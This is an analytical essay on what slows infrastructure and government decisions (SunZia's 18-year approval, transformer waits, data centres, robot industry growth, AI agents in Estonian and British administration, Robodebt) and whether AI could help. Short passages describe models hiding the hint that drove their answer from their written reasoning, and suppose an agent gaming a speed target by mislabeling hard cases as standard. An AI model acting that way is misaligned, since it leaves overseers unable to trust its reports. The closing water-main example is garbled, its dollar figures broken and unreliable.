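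A single high-voltage line commonly takes 5 to 13 years to approve in advanced economies and much less in China and India, according to International Energy Agency figures in PBS's *Stalled spending on electrical grids slows rollout of renewable energy*. China built its 12,000-megawatt Changji–Guquan line, about 3,300 kilometres long, in roughly three years. Germany planned its SuedLink line in 2014, then decided to bury it because people objected to pylons, which delayed completion from 2022 to 2028.

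Texas shows that a democracy can build power lines faster. It finished about 3,600 miles of line by early 2014, less than six years after its regulator chose a plan. Texas has its own grid, so one state regulator could make most of the decisions. Ansolabehere and colleagues explain that the state also involved the public early in exchange for shorter reviews. The Texas programme contributed to the nearly 4,000 miles of high-voltage line built nationally in 2013. In 2024 the country built 888 miles, according to Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025).

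### Where did SunZia's 18 years go?

SunZia, an $11 billion wind farm and power line, became fully operational in June 2026, according to Reuters' *Biggest Ever US Clean Energy Project is Complete After Nearly Two Decades* (2026). The line runs about 550 miles from New Mexico to Arizona. Heatmap's *The Long, Strange Success Story of America's Biggest Clean Energy Project* recounts its history, and *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich's Work to Deliver on the Promise*, from the senator's office, gives many of the dates.

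The first developer applied to the federal Bureau of Land Management in June 2008 and hoped to start operating by 2013. The bureau spent those five years studying routes. Near Tucson, one route needed the consent of the Tohono O'odham Nation, which refused. Another passed close to poor, mostly Latino neighbourhoods. The bureau reluctantly chose a third, through the San Pedro Valley, a largely unspoilt stretch of desert.

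The Pentagon conditionally accepted the New Mexico part of the route in 2011, but changed its mind in 2012 because the line might interfere with missile tests. After a study and months of negotiation, the developer agreed to bury five miles of the line, and the bureau approved it in January 2015. The developer didn't sign the agreement to use the land until September 2016, according to SunZia Transmission's *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project Annual Progress Report* (2026). New Mexico's utility commission then rejected the application because it didn't specify exactly where the line would go. Birdwatchers were also worried that cranes would fly into the wires.

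A second company, Pattern Energy, negotiated a new route with conservation groups. The new route required another federal review, which ended in May 2023 with the approval announced in the Department of the Interior's *Biden-Harris Administration Advances SunZia Southwest Transmission Project* (2023). Pattern started building the wind farm alongside the line in 2023 and put up 916 turbines, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency.

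| Period | What happened | Years | Main kind of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 to June 2013 | First federal study | 5.0 | Administrative work |
| June 2013 to January 2015 | Dispute with the Pentagon | 1.6 | Lack of agreement |
| January 2015 to December 2020 | State permits, opposition, new developer, new route | 5.9 | Mostly lack of agreement |
| December 2020 to May 2023 | Second federal study | 2.4 | Administrative work |
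| May 2023 to June 2026 | Preparation, construction and testing | 3.1 | Physical time |

If both federal studies had taken no time, SunZia would still have taken 10.6 years instead of 18, or 1.7 times as fast. Removing the disputes but keeping the studies would have saved almost exactly as much time. Without the studies or the disputes, the project would have taken about three years, close to the construction time of the much longer Chinese line. Any wait for equipment overlapped with the other periods, so it doesn't appear in the table.

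This split probably overstates the time spent on paperwork. The first study took five years partly because the bureau was bargaining with the military and deciding whose neighbourhood or valley the line should cross. The second study was necessary only because the first route had failed. In 2011 the Obama administration put SunZia on a list of seven power lines that would get faster coordination between agencies, but approval still took more than three years.

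A better planner could have prevented some of the disputes. Pattern's researchers studied where the cranes flew and recommended running the line through a wildlife refuge, next to an existing power line. This route avoided the largest flocks even though it crossed the refuge, and it stayed clear of the missile range, so none of the line had to be buried. An AI with good data on birds, land and missile tests might have suggested it in 2008. The refuge's defenders would still have had to accept the route, and Heatmap attributes their agreement largely to Pattern's willingness to negotiate in good faith.

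The San Pedro Valley was a harder case. The Tohono O'odham regard the whole valley as a cultural site, so moving the line a few hundred yards could not satisfy them. They and other groups sued in January 2024, but Pattern finished the line.

### What else would projects have to wait for?

Power lines and power stations need large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. The IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) found that buyers waited up to four years for a large transformer and two to three years for cables, nearly twice as long as in 2021. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* cites a mid-2025 survey in which buyers in the United States waited an average of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the kind used at power stations. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) still reports waits of up to four years for the largest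 units.

A developer who expects permits to take ten years can order transformers in the meantime. If the permits came through in a week, the developer might wait longer for transformers than the three years it took to build SunZia. Faster permitting would also let more projects start at once, which would lengthen the queue for transformers until factories could meet demand. Siemens Energy expects to open a transformer factory in North Carolina in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy plans to have a larger one running in Virginia by 2028.

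Some of this wait may be administrative. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker interviewed by POWER, says there is no shortage and that he can deliver a standard unit 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. He blames longer waits on utilities' approved-supplier lists and internal hierarchies. Tarver has a financial interest in this claim, since he adds 12 to 15 percent to the factory price. Utilities also have good reasons to test equipment that has to work for decades. But if he is partly right, AI could shorten the wait by helping utilities check unfamiliar suppliers.

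Gas turbines are scarce too. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the large ones, said in December 2025 that its orders stretched into 2029. Enki AI's *Grid Component Shortages*, a vendor's blog and so a weaker source, puts the wait at three to seven years.

Construction has been the main problem for nuclear plants. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence for two new reactors in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The first reactor began commercial operation in July 2023, more than ten years after workers poured its first concrete. Much of that time went on unfinished designs, faulty work that had to be redone, and the main contractor's bankruptcy. China built its Fuqing 5 reactor in under six years.

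| Project | Total time | Paperwork | Left without paperwork | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SunZia | 18.0 years | 7.4 years | 10.6 years | 1.7 times |
| First new Vogtle reactor | 15.3 years | 3.9 years | 11.4 years | 1.3 times |
| Connecting a typical US power station | Over 5 years | Over 3 years | About 2 years | About 2.5 times |

The last row is only rough, because it subtracts one median from another and counts the whole wait for a connection agreement as paperwork.

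Vogtle's long construction shows that physical processes, such as concrete setting, account for only part of the time spent on a building site. Some delays, such as redoing concrete poured in the wrong place, are avoidable. An AI that finished the design before work began, caught errors early and kept crews supplied might bring American reactor construction times closer to China's. That could save more time than instant licensing would. American regulators have already become faster, and in December 2025 they finished the safety review for TerraPower's new reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months.

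### AI data centres as a test

AI companies have plenty of money and expertise, and they can use the best models to plan their buildings. According to Heatmap, a handful of technology companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026, much of it on data centres and the energy to run them. If clever planning could remove most construction delays, these data centres should be the first to avoid them.

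In 2024, in one of the fastest builds, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. It used an empty factory and ran mobile gas turbines while it waited for enough power from the grid. The company maintained that temporary turbines needed no permit, and the county issued one for 15 of them only in July 2025. xAI started on a second site, Colossus 2, in March 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that by September 2026 the site's computers had 946 megawatts of power, more than those of any other operating AI data centre. xAI reached that capacity, nearly a third of what SunZia's line can carry, in about 18 months.

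Other sites have had more ordinary problems. In late 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that wind and rain had kept contractors from pouring concrete at a site for OpenAI in Denton, Texas, delaying it by about 60 days. Bloomberg reported that two finished data centres in Santa Clara, California, stood empty because the city's utility could not yet supply them with power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. Local opposition has also delayed or stopped some projects.

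Many developers now plan to generate their own electricity, which avoids the wait for a grid connection. Heatmap describes an "unprecedented off-grid natural gas boom" driven by AI. But these developers must compete for turbines. They also compete with utilities for transformers, which could lengthen the wait for everyone else.

The supply of AI chips has grown fast, but its growth has slowed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. This is 2.5-fold growth a year, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Part of the increase comes from better chips, so chip factories haven't expanded nearly as fast. In a November 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely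 because newer chips suit the work better. Designers can improve a chip faster than a manufacturer can build a factory to make it, and AI can help with the design.

China, by contrast, has abundant energy and builds power lines quickly, but it lacks chips. Epoch AI estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Huawei makes far fewer chips than its American rival Nvidia, and even its best ones use more energy for the same work. China could probably install American chips very quickly if it had them, but US export controls prevent it from buying the best ones. To make its own, it needs equipment that the United States and its allies also restrict.

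The data centres count against a strong version of Dourado's argument. Companies facing slow grid connections used old factories and mobile turbines, and built in counties that welcomed them. But these workarounds suit data centres, which can be built almost anywhere. If a county rejects one, the company can build it in another state, whereas a power line from New Mexico to Arizona has to cross New Mexico.

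### Could robots build the factories?

If transformers, turbines and chips are scarce, AI might direct robots to build factories that make more of them and more robots. Such an industry could grow as fast as it copied itself, like the AI workers in Erdil and Besiroglu's argument. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI to start by directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. They estimate that once robots also did the manual work, the number of robots and factories could double about once a year using today's physical technology.

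The doubling time depends on how much new equipment the existing equipment makes each year, how much wears out, and how long new equipment takes to start working. Let *a* be the value of new equipment begun each year as a share of the existing stock, *d* the share that wears out, and *L* the wait in years. The growth rate *g* then satisfies:

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*) − *d*

The exponential term is needed because machines that start work today were begun *L* years ago, when the industry was smaller. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by *g*.

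Suppose $100 million of robots, factories and power supplies makes $50 million of new equipment a year, while $10 million wears out. If new equipment starts working immediately, the industry grows at a continuous rate of 40 percent a year and doubles in 1.7 years. Starting with 1,000 megawatts of power, it needs nine doublings to reach 512,000 megawatts, about what the United States uses on average.

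| Wait before new equipment works | Doubling time | Nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 years | 16 years |
| 1 year | 2.5 years | 22 years |
| 2 years | 3.1 years | 28 years |
| 4 years | 4.3 years | 39 years |

The numbers are invented, but waiting does slow growth. A four-year wait for a permit or a transformer more than doubles the time this industry needs to grow to a given size. To double every year despite a one-year wait, $100 million of equipment would have to make about $159 million of new equipment annually. That would be hard for a whole industry, including its mines and power stations, though perhaps not for an assembly plant that buys its parts.

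Equipment that runs day and night would make more, and better designs would make it cheaper, so the doubling time could also shrink as the industry grew. Several inputs could stall it:

- Energy is less of an obstacle than it may seem. A solar panel produces as much energy as it took to make in roughly a year, so an industry doubling every two or three years could in principle power its own expansion.
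- Minerals may be harder. S&P Global found in 2024 that an American mine takes an average of nearly 29 years to go from discovery to production. Much of that goes on exploration, permits and lawsuits, and robots would shorten only the digging.
- Land is plentiful in total. Generating 512,000 megawatts on average from solar panels would take something like 19,000 square miles, about the size of Vermont and New Hampshire combined. Someone already owns or uses most of it, and every further doubling would need as much again.
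- Precision equipment is probably the hardest to copy. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it ships a few dozen of them a year. A robot industry that could make everything except chips would grow only as fast as it could buy them.

An industry could ease these shortages by, for instance, substituting aluminium for copper or using less advanced chips in its robots. It would need to do this for every essential input, or the scarcest one would limit production.

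### What can robots do in late 2026?

Robots have begun to do useful factory work that nobody programmed step by step. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. The same month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks.

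The second result may be more surprising, because these models were not built mainly to control robots. If general models keep improving at this as fast as they have at software, robots may not need years of separate training for each new job. This weakens the common argument, also found in The Gradient's 2023 essay, that progress in robotics lags far behind progress in language.

But picking and packing is a small part of building a factory. At 96 percent success per step, a robot would complete 20 steps in a row without a mistake only 44 percent of the time, and 100 steps less than 2 percent. A nearby worker can pick up a dropped part, but in a factory without people, the robots would have to notice and fix their own mistakes and repair the machines and one another. A simulation leaves out much of what makes this hard, such as worn bolts, slippery surfaces and motors that overheat. Neither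 result shows that robots can install a transformer, wire a building or run a mine.

There are also too few robots. About 4.7 million industrial robots were working worldwide in 2024, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics. At that rate the number doubles every eight years. Most were fixed arms that repeated one movement, and humanoids were still a tiny fraction of the total. Demand could speed up this growth a great deal, as it did for AI chips, but the first robot factories will have to wait for permits, transformers and human electricians like any other factory.

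AI may help construction sooner by directing workers than by replacing them with robots. About 8 million people build, maintain and run electricity grids, and the IEA estimates that the world will need another 1.5 million by 2030. AI advice might speed up experienced electricians and, if licensing rules allowed it, let apprentices do work that now takes years of training. This would ease the shortage of skilled workers.

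## How much of government's work could AI do?

Federal environmental studies took up 7.4 of SunZia's 18 years. Such studies, like licences, benefit claims and consultations, consist largely of administrative work, much of which AI can now do. But while doing this work, officials also make decisions that only they have the legal authority to make. How much time AI could save depends partly on whether governments can separate those decisions from the administrative work.

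### Agents that decide routine cases

*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the fullest cases for giving this work to AI agents. Luukas Ilves is Estonia's former chief information officer (ComplexDiscovery, *The Agentic State*, covering a later version of the paper).

One argument is that governments have mostly turned paper forms into online forms without changing how offices work. Ordinary software needs tidy data and fixed rules, so officials still have to handle cases involving scanned letters, inconsistent databases or unusual circumstances. An AI agent could read the whole file, check it against the rules and their purpose, and issue a decision. It would pass only the most complex or novel cases to people.

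Managers would give the agent a target instead of a procedure. One example is to approve 90 percent of construction permits within ten days while strictly enforcing zoning and climate standards. Another is to process routine benefit claims with over 97 percent accuracy and explain each decision in plain language. Officials would supervise the agents and decide the exceptions. Ilves and colleagues also expect less corruption, because the system would log every decision and leave fewer chances to demand a bribe.

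These targets are illustrative, and the paper acknowledges that even the most digitally advanced governments are only beginning to experiment. An agency could also meet the permit target without speeding up the projects that matter most. Most energy-related environmental reviews in the United States are already quick, but SunZia's were not. An accuracy rate of 97 percent would mean 30,000 wrong decisions in a million claims. That may still be better than people do, since overpayments and underpayments made up about 11 percent of American food-aid spending in 2024.

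How quickly the hard cases get decided depends on what the government does with the time it saves. Suppose an office receives 100 applications a month. Ninety are routine and take two hours each, and ten are hard and take 20 hours each, which makes 380 hours of work. If AI agents decide all the routine cases, 200 hours remain. If the office keeps its staff, they can get through hard cases almost twice as fast. If the government cuts the staff by half, the remaining staff have 190 hours for 200 hours of work, and a backlog builds up.

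### One felling permit, step by step

Estonia automated one kind of permit almost completely before current AI existed. A forest owner who wants to cut down trees sends a notification to the Environmental Board, whose software can approve it within seconds. The board issues tens of thousands of these permits a year, according to Pilving's slides on Estonian Supreme Court rulings, *Requirements for electronic procedures in the recent case law*.

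In May 2021 the board's software took seconds to issue permits for felling on land in Pärnu County that was part of Estonia's "green network", a system of natural areas that helps preserve ecosystems. A local association sued, and the Supreme Court overturned the permits in September 2023, 28 months after they were issued, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The software had not assessed the effect on the network, and the board had not told the public before issuing the permits.

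ERR News' *Estonia's top court* reports that the court wanted people to have time to object, and suggested a week or ten days. An application for land in the green network would then go through roughly these steps:

| Step | Kind of work | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| The owner describes the planned felling | Drafting | Little, since the form is short |
| The board checks the land, the forest data and the planning rules | Reading and checking | Software already does it in seconds |
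| The public can see the notification and object | Waiting period required by law | Nothing, unless the law changes |
| The board considers the objections and the effect on the network | Reading and checking | A great deal |
| The board decides whether the felling is acceptable, and on what conditions | Legal authority | Better advice, and in standard cases perhaps the decision |
| The board explains its decision | Drafting | A great deal |
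| Opponents can go to court | Waiting period, then legal authority | Better arguments on both sides, but a judge still decides |

Nearly all of the time in an uncontested case is the ten-day notice period, so faster software would save almost no time. Better software could still improve the decision. The old system had no instructions for the green network, whereas an AI agent could read the county plan, a habitat survey and the neighbours' objections, then write an assessment of that piece of forest.

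It is less clear whether the agent could also make the decision. According to Pilving's summary, the ruling allows automation of standard decisions, even those that involve some discretion, but requires a human official for complex or atypical ones. ERR News describes a looser rule, under which a person has to take part if the available technology can't meet the legal requirements. The limit on automation would move as AI improves under ERR's version but stay fixed under Pilving's.

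In another case Pilving describes, a man tried to renew his weapons permit online, but the police portal rejected his application because it lacked a psychiatrist's certificate. He couldn't get one in time because of long waiting lists. The court excused his late application and pointed out that authorities must accept incomplete applications and set a deadline for the missing documents. An AI agent could easily have accepted the application and set the deadline, though the man would still have had to wait for a psychiatrist.

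### What have governments measured?

In 2025 the British government tested Consult, an AI tool that sorts responses to public consultations by theme, on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The government reported that the tool took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking its work. Checking took most of the time, but reading every response by hand would have taken far longer. The government forecasts that Consult could save officials 75,000 days a year.

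Another British tool, Extract, turns old planning documents and maps into digital data. In trials with councils, it took about three minutes per record, compared with one to two hours by hand. The digital data should make it easier to find out which rules apply to a plot of land, but Extract doesn't decide whether anyone may build there. The trials didn't measure whether planning decisions came sooner.

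Saving time on a task doesn't always mean that an office gets more done. Around 20,000 British civil servants who tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024 reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 percent of their working time. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial of the same assistant and found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. Today's agents can do much more, so these results are a poor guide to how much time AI could save now, but they show why researchers should count finished cases as well as minutes saved.

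In the United States, AI can already draft parts of environmental impact statements. *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes a test that PNNL, a government laboratory, developed with OpenAI. The test gave AI coding agents 102 drafting tasks from real statements by 19 agencies. The agents wrote promising drafts but still needed human oversight. According to Department of Energy slides, 19 experts thought such agents could save at most one to five hours per subsection, or roughly 15 percent of drafting time.

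Experts estimated that figure, and newer agents might save more. But even if SunZia's federal studies had consisted entirely of drafting, a 15 percent saving would have removed only 1.1 years from an 18-year project. In 2024 PNNL put the cost of a full statement at $100,000 to $1 million. The lower amount would pay one expert for perhaps six months, but a statement usually takes at least two years. If those costs include most of the staff time, some statements must sit untouched for most of that period. An AI that kept work on every statement going might therefore save more time than one that only wrote faster.

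The laboratory's related tools search more than 140,000 older documents and process public comments. A campaign group's article, *AI is entering federal permitting. Public oversight must keep up*, says the tools are still being tested, though it supports the idea of helping the public find past decisions and chances to comment.

American plans to use AI to write and repeal regulations have been bolder, but there are fewer results. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. The department's chief lawyer said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he told staff. In a demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but, according to one employee, seemed to lack the regulation's text. The department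 had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

At the housing department, an AI tool called SweetREX reviews existing regulations and proposes deletions. Its reviewer guide, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), tells staff to record their changes in a spreadsheet, which the AI turns into draft legal documents. Documents obtained by FedScoop instruct reviewers to treat elimination as the default and to write down their reasons if they disagree, so agreeing with the tool takes less work than disagreeing. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that the documents don't show whether the department has written or repealed any rule because of the tool.

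Estonia and Austria have concentrated on giving automated decisions a clear legal basis. Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, reports that it passed a law on automated administrative procedures by 46 votes to 7. The law passed on 17 June 2026, the same day as the postal law described in Omniva's *Postal Act Adopted by the Estonian Parliament Modernizes Postal Services* (2026). Agencies must explain why the system made a decision and how to challenge it. Parliament also gave about €11 million to projects in the national AI programme, Eesti.ai. Tallinn Digital Summit's *How to Thrive in the Agentic Era?* says the programme aims to double the value of Estonian labour by 2035 and grow the economy by 50 percent within a decade. That growth would average about 4 percent a year, and nobody can yet say how much of it AI will deliver.

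In September 2026 the lower house of Austria's parliament voted to allow fully automated decisions, as APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports. The law also covers "no-stop" procedures, in which the state pays a benefit without waiting for an application. Austria already pays family allowances this way. No-stop procedures could save people more time than an AI that helps them fill in a form.

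### Why might decisions stay slow?

When a machine speeds up one step, work can pile up at the next. Suppose a senior lawyer can review ten draft decisions a week and receives eight. If the drafts arrive at random and vary in difficulty, the average time to get through review, by a standard queueing formula, is 1/(10 − 8), or half a week. If AI raises arrivals to 9.5 a week, the average rises to two weeks. At ten or more, the backlog keeps growing until someone adds reviewers or sends fewer drafts.

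Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, thinks agencies should accept this limit and use AI only as much as staff can properly review. He compares AI to a capable junior employee whose work needs checking. A lawyer can easily check whether the AI understood one court case by reading it, but confirming that a rule fits every relevant precedent might take as long as the original research. The Department of Transportation may find this kind of review difficult, since it had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees by January 2026, including more than 100 lawyers.

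A second AI system could also help with the reviewing by looking for errors in the first one's draft and pointing the lawyer to the doubtful passages. Ascher suggests testing AI summaries of public comments against summaries that agencies had already written for earlier rules. If the AI did consistently well, staff could get through more work by checking only a sample, provided that courts accepted this.

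American courts can strike down a regulation if the agency didn't give adequate reasons for it or ignored important public comments. In SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules written with AI. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) also reports concerns that AI could make decisions harder to explain and defend.

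A rule that loses in court can take longer than one that an agency writes slowly. Let *T* be the time to write a rule, *L* the length of a lawsuit, and *p* the chance that the rule survives. If the agency starts again after every defeat, the expected time spent writing rules and losing lawsuits is:

*T* + (1/*p* − 1) × (*T* + *L*)

Suppose a careful rule takes 24 months to write and survives in court 90 percent of the time, while a hasty one takes 12 months and survives half the time. If a lawsuit lasts 18 months, the careful method takes about 29 months on average to produce a rule that survives, and the hasty one takes 42. The hasty method is faster only if its rules survive at least 64 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, and AI could also raise the chance of survival by finding weak arguments before opponents do, though that would take longer than the 20 minutes Gemini needs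 to write a draft.

Other steps take time no matter how good the draft is. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a major rule before the agency proposes it, and another 90 before it becomes final. In between, the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment. A final rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication.

Old rules also accumulate. Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official, describes in *Recoding America* (2023) how California's unemployment office fell far behind during the pandemic. Decades of laws, court decisions and computer systems had piled up, and agencies rarely removed an old layer when they added a new one. One claims processor still thought of himself as the new guy after 17 years. The office hired thousands of people, but they couldn't handle complicated claims and took up the time of experienced colleagues who could.

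An AI agent doesn't need 17 years to learn the rules, so it could remove much of this bottleneck. It would have more trouble when two rules conflict or when the office follows an unwritten habit. And if software can handle a thousand-page rulebook, legislators have less reason to shorten it, and people who want to challenge a decision may need their own AI to understand it.

### Could AI simplify the rules instead?

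The best reply to Pahlka's problem is that governments could use AI to clear out old rules as well as to follow them, a possibility she notes in *AI Meets the Cascade of Rigidity* (2024). San Francisco's city attorney and a Stanford research group used an AI tool to search the city's laws for reports that departments had to write, which would have been very slow by hand. They found nearly 500, and in 2025 the city attorney proposed dropping or changing more than a third of them. The city's elected supervisors still had to vote on the changes.

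Simplification doesn't always need AI. Michigan's application for public benefits used to be 42 pages long, with more than 1,000 questions. The state worked with a design company called Civilla to cut it by about 80 percent in 2018, years before ChatGPT. The designers interviewed applicants and staff, traced each question back to the law, and persuaded officials that many questions weren't necessary. AI could trace the questions very quickly and conduct some of the interviews, but officials would still have to agree to remove their questions.

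Estonia's parliament removed several requirements the same day it passed the law on automated procedures. Owners of new private houses will send a simple notice instead of applying for an occupancy permit, and small boiler plants will register instead of applying for air pollution permits. These changes may save more time than automation would, because officials will no longer have to process those applications. By comparison, the government expects a new database for drafting laws to save officials 1,855 working days a year, the work of about eight people.

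But at the same sitting, parliament added a step for nuclear power stations, which will need its approval as well as the government's and the regulator's. Members evidently wanted a say in whether Estonia builds one. An AI looking for unnecessary steps could list this one, but it couldn't show that they were wrong to want it.

### What have automated errors cost?

Two of the best-known failures of automated government predate current AI. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took their annual income from tax records and often spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they were unemployed and entitled to benefits. The scheme then demanded money back unless the person could prove they had not been overpaid.

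Before Robodebt, staff looked into about 20,000 such discrepancies a year. Under the scheme, the department began looking into about 20,000 a week. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and abandoned the averaging only in November 2019, more than three years after the scheme's expansion. The government settled a class action in 2020 by refunding or cancelling debts and paying A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

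In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. From 2013 it used a computer model to choose which claims to investigate, and people without Dutch nationality got higher risk scores. Officials who checked the claims didn't know why the model had picked them. For a small mistake, the authority often demanded back a whole year's benefits, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

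A current AI model would easily spot the flaw in Robodebt's arithmetic, but people spotted it too, and the government's own lawyers warned in 2014 that the method might be unlawful. In the Dutch case, officials and courts upheld the harsh repayment rule for years. More intelligent analysis would have helped only if someone with authority had acted on it. A capable AI agent told to recover as much money as possible might even have written more convincing letters demanding repayment.

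Automation made these failures worse by letting the government make mistakes faster than people could appeal. Keeping an official involved does not necessarily prevent such mistakes. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used software called MIDAS to detect unemployment fraud. A state review later found that 93 percent of the fully automated accusations it checked were wrong, as were 44 percent of those in which staff played some part.

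In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues note that studies of the Dutch and Michigan cases often trace the failures to too much focus on the decision itself and too little on the steps before and after it. A test of an AI agent should therefore follow a whole case, from gathering the records to handling the appeal. They reviewed 1,304 papers that introduce tests for AI agents and found none that combined realistic public-sector work, tasks connected in this way, and reporting on fairness and cost as well as accuracy. An agency thus can't tell from published scores whether its own agent would do well or badly.

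### Is it legitimate for an agent to decide?

Even an accurate agent may lack the right to exercise public power. Voters can remove a minister, and a court can question an official, but neither can hold software responsible. Rystrøm and colleagues add that an agent that only prepares a file still makes small choices, such as which evidence to include and how to present it. An official who signs the decision may never learn what the agent left out. Over time, power could move from officials to systems that nobody can properly direct.

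Ilves and colleagues reply that officials already sign work by interns and other staff, so the person responsible for a decision is often not the one who prepared it. They propose legally tying every AI agent to a person or institution, requiring it to log its reasoning, and letting people contest high-risk decisions. Agencies would also publish their error rates and measures of fairness. With these safeguards, an automated decision might be easier to examine than one by an overworked clerk who wrote nothing down.

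The logs may be less useful than they sound. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found that AI models often changed their answer because of a hint without mentioning the hint in their written reasoning. A log of that reasoning could therefore look sensible but leave out what decided the case. Agencies could partly get around this by changing a detail such as an applicant's nationality and seeing whether the agent's decision changes, a test that is harder to run on a human official.

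Tying AI agents to people is also contentious. Estonia's government wants to let people register a code for an AI agent that acts on their behalf, so that authorities can tell whose agent it is. Experts quoted in Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) say the plan could create security risks and fail to achieve its aims. The government narrowed the plan so that, at first, each person can register only one agent. Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia’s Code for AI* that the cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026, and points out that the plan raises the harder question of who authorised the agent's actions.

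The objection is strongest against what *The Agentic State* calls "living laws". Legislators would set broad goals, and agents would adjust specific rules and thresholds with little or no human involvement. A city's agent might look for the cheapest way to bring air pollution below a dangerous level. But each option would burden different people, such as drivers, factory workers or households with wood stoves, so choosing one is a political decision. People also need to know the rules before they buy a car or a stove. Ilves and colleagues answer that agencies already set many details without a vote, and that citizens' juries or parliamentary committees could supervise the changes. They don't say which kind of oversight would be enough.

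The Estonian court's distinction between standard and atypical decisions seems a sensible compromise for individual cases, but someone or something has to sort them. The felling software failed because it treated an unusual piece of forest as ordinary. AI agents should be much better at noticing such differences, but an agent with a target for speed would have an incentive to label difficult cases as standard. An agency could guard against this by having people check a random sample of the cases the agent labeled standard.

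A government could also let anyone ask for a human decision. Ilves and colleagues worry that too many people would ask, and consider whether those who do should have to wait longer or pay a fee. Under Robodebt, the government would have charged this fee to people it was already wrongly asking for money.

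## Could AI help people who disagree reach agreements?

Disputes took up about 7.5 of SunZia's 18 years, as much time as the federal studies. Economists have long studied why people fail to agree even when a deal would benefit all of them, and their work suggests which of these failures AI could prevent.

### The rancher and the farmer

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the rancher will add the steer only if it brings in more than $3. If the law lets cattle roam, the farmer will pay up to $3 to keep the steer away, so the rancher would give up $3 by adding it. The herd ends up the same size under either law, though the farmer is better off if the rancher has to pay.

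Coase argued that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will trade those rights whenever a trade raises the total value of what they produce. He called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption", because people have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. The costs of doing this, called transaction costs, often exceed the gain from the deal. Where factory smoke affects a vast number of people, Coase thought government regulation might work better than bargaining.

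Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that AI could remove most of these costs. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Everyone would have an AI agent that knew their preferences and could negotiate with millions of other agents. A family with an asthmatic child, for example, could have its agent charge diesel lorries for using its street. A delivery company's agent would then pay the fee or choose another route. Obadia (2026) sets out a similar vision in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research.

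Krier doesn't think bargaining can replace the state. Courts would still have to enforce contracts, and voters would still have to decide who starts with which rights. Those starting rights matter because a poor farmer might sell the right to clean air cheaply just to get cash. Krier would also settle some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by giving everyone an equal vote whatever their wealth.

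### Fifty households and a water main

Suppose a new water main is worth $100,000 to a city, and laying it does $1,000 of harm to each of the 50 households on one street through noise, dust and lost parking. Building the main creates a net gain of $50,000. If the households have the right to refuse, the city can pay them $1,200 each, or $60,000 in total, and still come out $40,000 ahead. If the city has the right to dig, the households would pay at most $50,000 to stop it, which is less than the main is worth to the city. If bargaining is free, the city lays the main in both cases.

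Now suppose the city has to spend 1 per household on visits, lawyers and paperwork. This adds up to 50, so the entire gain disappears. If AI agents could do the same work for 0.01 per household, the total would be 0.50.

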